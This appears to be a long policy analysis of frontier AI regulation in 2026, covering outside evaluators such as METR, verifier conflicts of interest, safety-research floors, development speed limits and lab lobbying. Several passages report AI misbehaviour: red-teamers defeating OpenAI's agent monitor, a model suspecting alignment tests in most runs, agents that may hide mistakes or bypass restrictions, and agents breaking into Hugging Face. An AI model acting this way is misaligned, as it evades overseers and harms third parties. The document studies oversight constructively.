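The comparison of Anthropic's public and private reports is better evidence for letting outsiders in. The public report, from August, described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. It thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two was plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports METR's response that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a figure of 1.97, and that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic's public sentence was not false, so an auditor looking for false statements might have passed it. Only someone with both reports could see that it gave the wrong impression.

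METR also disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A company that sets its own threshold normally also decides when its models have crossed it, but here the public has a second opinion from people who saw the private report.

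It is less clear how much of this came from the September promise. METR's staff had started work on 12 August, before Amodei's announcement, and the project grew out of earlier reviews. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it used free computing credits, mostly for data analysis.

The redactions are a more serious limit. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That worry is reasonable, because a rival could benefit from details of how a lab speeds up its research. But readers now have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points instead of Anthropic's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, credits Anthropic for allowing the investigation and urges Congress to subpoena the full report. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could simply ask for the unredacted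 version of a verifier's report.

Outsiders have found faults at OpenAI too. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving agents inside the company, and found several new weaknesses. A single METR employee had also found some in a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March. Two people can evidently do useful work in less than a month if a company gives them enough access.

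### Few evaluators, and companies that choose them

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic and too easy to dismiss. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot send its supervisor away, and Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with people from the labs. Gyges writes that an accountant with comparable ties would generally have to decline the audit.

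A law could fix the problem of dismissal fairly easily. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers must always have a verifier, and the verifier can go directly to the government. Ties between evaluators and labs are harder to address. People who can assess a frontier model have usually worked at a lab, trained with people who did, or might want to work at one. A strict ban on such connections would exclude many of the best evaluators, so Anthropic's framework suggests that evaluators disclose their interests and wait for a period before taking a job at a company they have evaluated.

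The shortage of people is just as hard to solve. METR's assessment covered one subject at one company, and it took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would have to judge a lab's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards across every catastrophic risk, and report at least twice a year. METR has some room to grow, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. The bill would let verifiers subcontract parts of the work to specialists and would have Congress's audit office report each year on whether there are enough verifiers. But the government cannot quickly produce experts by licensing them, and the labs compete for the same people.

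There is a further conflict of interest when a company hires and pays its own verifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the bonds they were selling, and could switch agencies if they disliked the ratings. An AI lab could do the same with verifiers, and the competition that Policy Gradients welcomes might then reward leniency as much as skill. Accenture has a less direct conflict. It may do excellent technical work, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it commercial reasons to stay on good terms with AI suppliers.

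The FRONTIER Act is meant to discourage verifiers from being lenient. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to fall short, unless it had warned of the problem and proposed an adequate remedy. The Under Secretary can also order a fresh assessment at any time to check a finding. But the company still chooses which licensed verifier to use, and the July text does not stop it from switching to a more lenient one. The bill also shields verifiers from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, which may persuade more firms to become verifiers but gives them less reason to be careful.

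Anthropic's remedies go further on this point. Companies could pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator depended on one client. An agency could rate evaluators on the quality of their published reasoning, then randomly assign highly rated ones to companies, at least when the stakes are high. Random assignment would keep companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator. A capable government testing body would also avoid the problem of fees, but it would have to recruit from the same small pool of people.

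Evaluators also become targets once they hold a lab's secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and later probed its systems, though METR believed no sensitive information was lost. Anthropic wants the law to require security in proportion to the access an evaluator has. This could be expensive for a small nonprofit.

### An immature science, and models that suspect a test

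Even a large and impartial body of evaluators would lack agreed methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". A financial auditor can check a company's figures against known rules, but in Cotra's view AI companies do not yet make structured claims about loss of control that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and good scores on an alignment benchmark may show only that the model learned in training to do well on it. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally, wants the evidence made public so that other researchers can debate it and develop standards.

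That argument is a reason not to give any single evaluator's certificate too much legal weight. It is a weaker reason to deny access to models and records, because researchers need that access to develop better methods. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, says in the EconoTimes article that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

Models that recognise tests make the problem worse. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model may have behaved as it would have anyway, but an evaluator cannot easily tell whether it did.

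Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test runs. If those runs resemble real use, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves less than about 0.3% of the time. But if the model's written reasoning in 960 of the runs mentions that it might be under test, and the evaluator sets those runs aside as unreliable, the remaining 40 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7% at the same confidence level. Running more tests of the same kind would lower that limit only slowly, and a model might also suspect a test without writing that down.

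A power to block models could make testing harder. When billions of dollars in sales depend on a good result, a company has more reason to train its models on situations that look like the official test, whether or not anyone intends to cheat. Keeping the tests secret and changing them often would help, but a model may still notice that a scenario is artificial.

Embedded evaluators can partly address this problem because they can study what a model does in the company's ordinary work. If a coding agent has carried out a million internal tasks, they can check its logs for signs that it may have hidden mistakes or bypassed restrictions when it had less reason to suspect a test. They can also examine how the company trained the model and ask staff about odd behaviour. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar approach with four assurance levels, from a short audit of a system to continuous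 checking designed to withstand deception. However, ordinary work rarely gives a model the chance to do something catastrophic, so good conduct on routine tasks is weak evidence of how it would behave when the stakes are high.

These limits are a reason for laws to let evaluators judge a lab's monitoring, security and decisions as well as its test scores. The FRONTIER Act does this for the largest companies. Even when evaluators cannot establish that a model is trustworthy, they can check whether the company would notice an untrustworthy model and be able to stop it.

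## The case for ordering safety research or limiting the pace

An outside evaluator may find that a lab cannot reliably tell whether its newest model deceives its staff, but someone still has to invent a way to do so. If the lab spends too little on that research, or if models improve faster than the research does, inspectors will report the problem accurately but it will remain unsolved. Some people therefore want governments to go beyond inspection, either by setting how much safety research a lab must do or by making the lab wait until the research has caught up.

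In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; published in *Science* in May 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argued that safety research gets too few resources. They cited estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. They also wrote that training a bigger model with more computing power can make it more capable, but does not make it honest or reveal how it reaches its decisions.

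By September 2026 Amodei was arguing that capabilities were also outrunning the research. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too simple to teach researchers much about alignment. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study those faults directly, and he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face in July, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet.

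### A minimum for safety research

Bengio and colleagues asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. No bill now before Congress appears to set a legal minimum for safety funding, staff or computing power. The best-known pledge of this kind, OpenAI's 2023 promise of a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, was voluntary. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, comes closer to a regulatory design. It proposes that the government could require a lab to use one share of its computing power to serve customers and another for safety research, leaving the rest for making models more capable.

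A hypothetical lab spends $9 billion a year on research, including salaries and computing power, and $900 million of that counts as safety research on a strict definition. A one-third floor would require $3 billion, which is $2.1 billion more than the lab spends on safety now. It could take the money from capability research, which would fall from $8.1 billion to $6 billion, a cut of about a quarter. To leave capability research untouched, it would have to raise its total budget to $12.15 billion, because the required safety spending grows with the budget.

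Or it could change its accounts. Suppose the $8.1 billion already includes the following work.

| Existing work | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Training models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests | $1 billion |
| Protecting weights and internal networks | $600 million |
| Filters that stop customers misusing models | $300 million |
| Routine testing before release | $200 million |

These items add up to $2.1 billion. If the lab reclassifies them as safety, it meets the floor without reassigning any researchers or running any new experiments. It would not quite be lying, since all four do make models safer in some way. Bengio and colleagues wanted the money to support a list of research broad enough to include much of this work. The list covers honesty and interpretability (understanding a model's inner workings), but also robustness in new situations, tests for dangerous abilities,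 reducing bias, and defences against misuse. That breadth is reasonable in an appeal to a whole industry, but in a statute it would give accountants a lot of freedom to decide what counts as safety research.

A minimum number of safety staff would have the same weakness, because a company could meet it by changing job titles. The use of computing power is a little harder to misreport. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, though it is harder to tell safety research from capability research.

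Gan also offers a way to estimate the effects of requiring a minimum share of computing power for safety research. His reference lab uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. If the lab raised safety's share of research computing to a third by taking computing power from capability research, safety would get about 18% of the total and capability research about 37%. Gan assumes that progress is proportional to the square root of the computing power used, so capability research would go about 14% slower. If the computing power came from customers instead, safety would need 25% of the total and the customers' share would drop from 45% to 25%.

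In Gan's scenario, a lab that goes at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. Raising safety research to about 15% of computing power, by diverting it from customers, lowers the chance to 58%, and doing most of the extra safety work early lowers it to 51%. The 75% is an assumption, as Gan makes clear, and so is the rate at which computing power produces safety knowledge. The result is a good argument for spending early if the research works, but it doesn't show whether a legal minimum for safety research would produce research that works.

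### Who decides what counts

Suppose a team builds a tool that catches a coding agent's lies by comparing what the agent did with what it reported. This is alignment research, but when the lab uses the tool in training, the agent also makes fewer mistakes, sells better and does more of the work on the next model. A rule that excluded anything commercially useful would exclude this tool. It would also have excluded training on human ratings of a model's answers, which alignment researchers helped develop and which made chatbots much more useful. But a rule that included everything with some safety benefit would let the lab in the example above count its $2.1 billion of relabelled work as safety research.

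The company knows best what each project is for, but it also has the most to gain from a broad definition of safety research. An agency could publish a list of approved subjects, though a new line of research might then have to wait for officials to add it. A panel of outside researchers could review a sample of projects and ask whether the lab would have funded them without a requirement. That is probably the right test, but the panel would often have to guess at the company's motives.

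The AI Futures Project would prefer the compulsory research to be transparent. Publishing it would let other scientists judge whether a project was worth doing and let rival labs use the results. But publishing a method that also improves capabilities would speed up every lab, including those that do no safety research.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes that the government instead specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A lab that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move resources either into safety and society's defences or into spreading existing AI more widely. A lab that chose the second option would do no extra alignment research, but it would slow the work that caused concern. Officials would still need to be able to recognise that work.

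A law can quickly raise a lab's safety budget, but not the supply of experienced alignment researchers. Labs can, however, move other skilled staff to safety work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders of its capability research. Some of them will need time to learn the field.

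### Proof of safety first

Another approach makes permission to continue depend on results instead of setting budgets. Bengio and colleagues want frontier developers to carry the burden of proof by writing a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable, based on claims that evidence could disprove. Companies already write safety cases for aircraft and medical devices.

In its case for a coding agent that it uses internally, a lab might claim that the agent cannot copy its own weights, that a monitoring system catches at least 99% of sabotage attempts, and that staff can shut the agent down within a minute. Outside testers would then attack each claim. If they got past the monitor in one attempt out of ten, the case would fail, and the lab could not continue until it had fixed the monitor or restricted the agent. The lab would therefore have a strong reason to fund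 the missing research, and nobody would have to define that research or measure spending on it.

The EU's Code of Practice already requires companies to argue that their risks are acceptable, but they can release a model without the AI Office accepting the argument. Bengio and colleagues want governments to set the risk thresholds and hold developers liable if their claims prove false. For exceptionally capable systems, they want governments to be ready to license development and to halt it if worrying abilities appear. Requirements would tighten automatically as models passed certain milestones and relax if progress slowed. Someone who doubts that AI will become dangerous would give up little by supporting this, since it is easy to show that a weak model is safe.

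A requirement to show that a model is safe is difficult to apply to strong models. Bengio and colleagues themselves warn that tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out. If a regulator demanded proof of safety, the most capable models might all fail, and the requirement would amount to a ban. If it accepted weaker evidence, it could end up approving models because the arguments for them were well written. Many supporters would accept a ban and say that a company that cannot show its model is safe should not build a stronger one.

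### Amodei's speed limit

The fourth of Amodei's five principles is the waiting period. After a lab finished training a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Amodei thinks models cannot yet build their successors without human help but could "in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

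Suppose a lab finishes a model every 120 days and immediately uses it to help build the next one. If the lab had to wait 90 days first, each model would help for only the last 30 days of the cycle, unless the lab made the cycle longer. Under Anthropic's own 14-day wait, it would help for 106 days. The lab could keep using its previous model during the wait, so research would continue, but each improvement would take longer to feed into the next. Staff would also have time to study the new model before it starts changing the code that trains other models.

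Parekh explains that Anthropic's version lets safety and security teams use the new model during the wait. This is sensible because those teams need the best tools, but it brings back the problem of definition. A new model used for two months to write better monitoring software may also speed up the lab's other work.

A legislature would also have to decide what "significantly more capable" means, because a lab could avoid the wait by splitting one large improvement into several small ones. Parekh notes that Amodei credits OpenAI with a new metric based on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity gives a single number that is hard to dispute, but it may not track danger closely if a small improvement in prediction comes with a large improvement in hacking ability.

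The fifth principle, which is more restrictive, would set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of a model beyond them unless safety and security had improved to match. Amodei would also let government or licensed testers block internal training as well as releases. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend development only when a catastrophe seemed imminent, whereas Amodei's fifth principle would require a lab to stop at the threshold even if no one had found a specific danger. How much the rule slowed development would depend on the thresholds, which have not yet been written.

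Karpf objects that Amodei's earlier proposals, from September, all benefit Anthropic. A general slowdown would help the leading company stay ahead. The speed limit would less obviously help that company, because the company with the strongest model has the most to lose from leaving it idle.

### The employees' letter and the suit for a halt

Many people inside the labs want governments to be able to set the pace of AI development. On 28 July 2026, lab employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, with 1,134 signatures, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

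The signatories wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each act in their own interest and both end up worse off. If two labs both slow down, both are safer and neither falls behind. But each gains by speeding up whatever the other does, so both speed up. A law that binds both labs would remove this incentive, unlike a pledge by one of them. Because the labs are competitors, a private agreement to hold back their products could break antitrust law, a problem Geoff Penington of OpenAI raised when he signed.

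A day later, the letter had 1,224 signatures, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. He reproduces a count that found 546 signatories at Anthropic (about 10% of staff), 350 at OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 at Google (about 2%). Most employees did not sign, but OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive did, and both companies endorsed the letter. The signatories know more than most people about how fast the work is going. Their support is better evidence that people inside the labs are afraid than that any particular remedy would work, because they proposed none.

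On 12 November, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The suit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and lets courts order companies to stop them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs list five practices they consider unlawful, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

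Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the defendants' own statements. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs argue that the companies do not understand their systems, have already lost control of some of them, and have no realistic plan to prevent more harm.

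The executives' warnings may persuade the public more easily than a judge. A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property because of the practice, and a forecast of disaster does not meet that requirement. The judge would also have to decide which models count as new and when, if ever, the companies could start again, which legislators normally decide with the help of experts. An order would bind only the companies in the case, so other developers could continue. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled on the claims.

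### What a slowdown could cost

No American law can make a Chinese lab wait, which is partly why Amodei considers a halt "infeasible and undesirable" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Parekh reports that Amodei puts the American lead over China at no more than six to twelve months most of the time. One 90-day wait fits within that lead, but if three models in a row each slipped by the full 90 days, the total delay of about nine months could use it up. The real delay would be shorter, because labs could keep working with older models, but anyone who proposes limiting the pace should say how many times the limit can apply before the lead is gone. The employees' answer was to ask for an international effort from the start.

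Some people doubt that every company would go along, even domestically. Scientific American, covering an earlier call by Anthropic for a pause, quoted a prediction that "Elon Musk would never slow down". Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, according to Karpf, though praising an essay does not commit him to anything.

Delay also postpones whatever good AI would do. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease a few years before there was a cure. Suppose these cures would save a million lives a year. A 90-day delay would then mean about 250,000 more deaths. But with more than eight billion people alive, a delay that lowered the chance of human extinction by just 0.003 percentage points would save as many lives on average. Almost everyone who fears extinction from AI thinks the danger is far larger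 than that, so the dispute is mostly about whether waiting lowers it at all.

Slowing AI progress might not make it safer. Gan separates the danger of each further gain in capability from the danger of each month in which people use a model of a given strength. Slower progress spreads the same gains over more months, so it leaves the first danger unchanged and increases the second. A slowdown therefore reduces the overall danger only if safety research makes good use of the extra time. In one version of Gan's scenario, where it does, taking computing power from capability research instead of customers lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost three more percentage points, with a delay of little more than a month. But a lab that used the extra time for product launches would add to the exposure without gaining safety knowledge, which is a reason to combine a speed limit with some requirement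 to do safety research.

### Are these measures too weak?

Some critics consider pacing far too modest. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose comments Mowshowitz reproduces, accused the July letter of "softpedaling". He argued that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or one above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz defends the mild wording, arguing that a stronger letter would have attracted fewer signatures. He also thinks preparation is useful in its own right, since a government without tools for slowing AI when it needs them will have to improvise something worse.

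Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the standard that Anthropic wants others to copy "woefully inadequate" and doubts that a race to reach it makes up for the race to build superintelligence. But he agrees with Amodei that a new federal law should leave companies liable for the harm they cause and leave states free to regulate frontier models more strictly.

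The AI Futures Project's scheme could be as strict as these critics want. If the government required a lab to use all of its computing power for customers, the lab could do no capability research, and the floor would become a pause. But the lab could do no safety research either. A government that wanted a pause to solve alignment would have to set the customers' share lower and enforce the line between safety and capability research.

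Soares also doubts that security measures and oversight can contain machines that improve themselves. If he is right, a lab that waits 90 days and then resumes has only delayed the danger by 90 days, and only a halt that lasts until someone solves alignment would be enough. Bengio and colleagues allowed for something similar in 2023, when they wrote that if ensuring safety remained too difficult, "extreme governance measures" would be needed to stop competition and overconfidence from driving companies to cut corners.

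## How the companies have responded

Few frontier developers have opposed all regulation, and none has accepted every government proposal. OpenAI and Anthropic changed their positions the most between 2024 and 2026. Both now want mandatory federal rules, but they came to that position in different ways and still disagree about the terms.

### OpenAI

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the strict California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. In August of that year, Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to State Senator Wiener that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government and that the bill could drive engineers out of the state.

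A year later, with SB 53 before the legislature, OpenAI proposed a way around it. Chris Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, asked Newsom in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* to treat a developer as compliant with California's rules once it had either signed the EU's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the Code, and it had agreed to let CAISI evaluate its models. Lehane argued, correctly, that federal testers have security expertise and access to sensitive information that a state lacks. But a lab could have satisfied California with a CAISI agreement alone, and such an agreement is voluntary, concerns national security, and does not protect whistleblowers. The enacted law includes a much narrower version of the idea that applies only to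 incident reports.

Anthropic backed SB 53 and OpenAI did not endorse it, according to Fortune (2025). By September 2026, Lehane was listing SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported". Both accounts can be true only if OpenAI's support came after the bill passed.

OpenAI described a strategy it calls reverse federalism in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), published on 15 July. Under this strategy, states pass matching laws that become a national standard in practice, and Congress later adopts that standard. Lehane wanted the states to agree on safety frameworks with published risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. He warned against adding much else and thought states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

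Eight weeks later, Lehane (2026) went further in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writing that AI-accelerated research "demands more than voluntary commitments". He asked Congress for common testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, incident reporting, and shared measures of progress towards AI systems that improve themselves. He also wanted developers to be required to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and to notify in writing any organisation whose systems a model broke into during development or testing. These rules would cover only a handful of well-resourced labs.

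*OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists a compulsory alignment check before deployment among OpenAI's requests. Lehane's essay, however, describes that check as one OpenAI introduced for its own Astra model.

In the same essay, Lehane endorsed four California bills on independent assessors, standards for AI auditors, the screening of synthetic DNA orders, and chatbots for children. He admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before and attributed the change to a recent jump in capabilities. The endorsements came late enough to carry little risk, since the legislature had already passed all four bills and, by Stanciuc's account, Newsom had signed two of them the previous day.

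On 15 September Lehane told lawmakers that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including independent audits. It was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for third-party assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI also lobbied privately that month while senators negotiated a separate safety bill, as IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports.

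### Anthropic

In July 2024, Anthropic asked for amendments to SB 1047, objecting among other things to enforcement before any harm had occurred. After Senator Wiener accepted many of its changes, Anthropic told Governor Newsom in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but said it was not certain.

Anthropic supported the disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the company's shift in June 2026 from supporting those laws to supporting binding tests. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed the stronger language on independent evaluators, according to Terms.Law (2026).

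Anthropic's June framework gave legislators several options for blocking a dangerous model, but its draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, adopted one of the options most protective of developers. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to take its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the release. No other federal body could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. That clause would prevent the administration from restricting models without such a procedure, as it did with Anthropic's own Mythos-class models in June.

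About six weeks later, Amodei called for a power to block the training of models inside the company as well as their release. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" for his ideas outside Anthropic.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Opposed | Sought changes, then gave cautious approval |
| SB 53 (California) | No endorsement before it passed; now lists it as supported | Supported |
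| RAISE Act (New York) | Lists it as supported | Supported |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Supported | Supported |
| Massachusetts bill | Supports independent audits | Endorsed the evaluator language |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Supports parts, including audits | Unknown; promotes its own draft bill |

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

The voluntary agreements allow a comparison of all six companies.

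| Company | White House pledges, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU Code, 2025 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Did not sign | Signed | Safety chapter only | Signed |

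Meta refused to sign the Code, though it signed the other three. All four are voluntary, but only the Code is backed by a regulator. Joel Kaplan, Meta's global affairs chief, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

xAI accepted the part of the Code that covers loss of control and objected to the rest, especially the copyright rules. Google signed the whole Code while warning that it and the Act could slow AI development in Europe. Both Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, had said publicly that California should probably pass it.

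Musk supported that bill, but xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 to block its AI Act, which mainly addresses discrimination by systems that make decisions about people, such as whom to hire. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department joined on xAI's side two weeks later and that Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Three days later the court blocked the law. The suit did not concern frontier safety, but it showed other states that a developer and the federal government could jointly challenge a state AI law.

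### Should federal law override state law?

A lab trains one model for the whole country. If each state defines an incident differently, the lab's staff will spend time on forms that they could have spent on the incident. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want uniform national standards for this reason, according to Ripon Advance. The objection is that states have passed frontier safety laws and Congress has not, so a federal override could replace working rules with weaker ones or none.

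In 2025, a proposal in President Trump's budget bill would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years without creating federal safety rules to replace theirs. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei campaigned against it, and the Senate defeated it in July (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In Reason, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accused Amodei of understating the burden of state regulation, arguing that the leading state proposals went beyond transparency to audits and even criminal penalties. Audits have since become less controversial, at least among the largest labs. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed them in Illinois about a year later.

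The White House tried again in March 2026, when it asked Congress to displace some state AI rules in a framework that changed no law by itself. In *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026), Morgan Lewis expected broad preemption to have trouble winning support. The Great American AI Act draft of 4 June offered more in exchange, pairing federal audits with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Had Congress passed it that month, the freeze would have lasted until mid-2029, a long time in a field where the first White House pledges were less than three years old when the draft appeared.

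Anthropic says Congress should override state laws only with a law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, and only on the specific matters that the law covers. Under Anthropic's wording, courts would settle any doubt in favour of the states. In a passage from November that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei said a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling". For example, if a federal law gave labs 72 hours to report an incident, a floor would let Illinois demand a report within 24 hours, while a ceiling would not. He allowed for some exceptions, as he wanted states to be free to go further "in most areas".

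OpenAI has moved some way towards this view. In July Lehane warned of "chaos at the state level", but by September he was writing that laws could be harmonised without being frozen. The companies still differ on what to do if the only federal law that can pass is a weak one. Anthropic would leave state powers untouched. Lehane urged Congress not to let the perfect be the enemy of the good, which suggests that OpenAI would accept the weaker law, though he did not say whether it should displace state laws.

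### Should the rules cover internal use?

Companies have a practical reason to resist rules on unreleased models. A lab may train many experimental versions in a month and discard nearly all of them. If each one needed a risk assessment and a report, researchers would run fewer experiments, including safety experiments.

Rules that apply only once a model is released would miss some of the worst incidents so far. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an evaluation that involved no customers.

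When Lehane listed the essential elements of a state law in July, he did not mention internal use. In September he reported that OpenAI now monitors everything Astra does, including its written reasoning, and requires an alignment check before "broader internal deployment". He wanted monitoring to be mandatory, but he described the company's wider system for monitoring internal use as a voluntary effort that might later inform federal policy.

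OpenAI's internal check and the rule on internal models in Anthropic's framework both exempt small experiments and apply once a model becomes widely used or unusually dangerous. A legislature could write a workable duty along those lines, but it would have to decide who determines that a model has reached that point. Amodei's waiting period would go much further, because it would restrict what a company does with its own new model.

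### Should compliance protect a company from lawsuits?

In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favor of a state bill that would limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm. Its representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, warned of inconsistent state requirements and called for a federal framework, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. The case for such a limit is that companies should be able to know in advance what the law requires. If a jury can still bankrupt a company that follows every rule, the company may hold back useful products or move elsewhere.

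Anthropic rejects this trade. Its framework states that following a federal law should give a company no immunity, safe harbour or presumption against liability under state law. Amodei repeated the point in November and added that liability alone would not be enough.

A hypothetical lab promises in its safety framework to run ten tests, and its new model passes all ten. An engineer warns that the model can disable a hospital's backup systems, which none of the tests covers. The lab releases it anyway and patients die. If compliance were a complete defence, the patients' families would lose in court, because the lab did everything its framework required. Without that defence, they could argue that a careful company would have acted on the warning. The defence is most dangerous when companies write their own frameworks, because a lab could then choose tests that protect it from being sued.

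Anthropic is giving up less than it might seem, because Amodei wants companies to pay only when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. A careful lab could therefore cause a disaster and owe nothing.

### Lobbying and election money

OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, nearly double its earlier figure, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, nearly triple. Google's spending held steady at around $6.5 million and Microsoft's at around $5 million. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* gives these figures, citing disclosures examined by the Financial Times. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia in the second quarter.

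Lobbying spending rose again from July to September. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier, according to an analysis of new filings in POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any large technology company. The filings cover all of a company's federal lobbying, so these totals don't show how much was spent on safety rules.

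Far more money went into elections. AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the November 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to two rival networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates.

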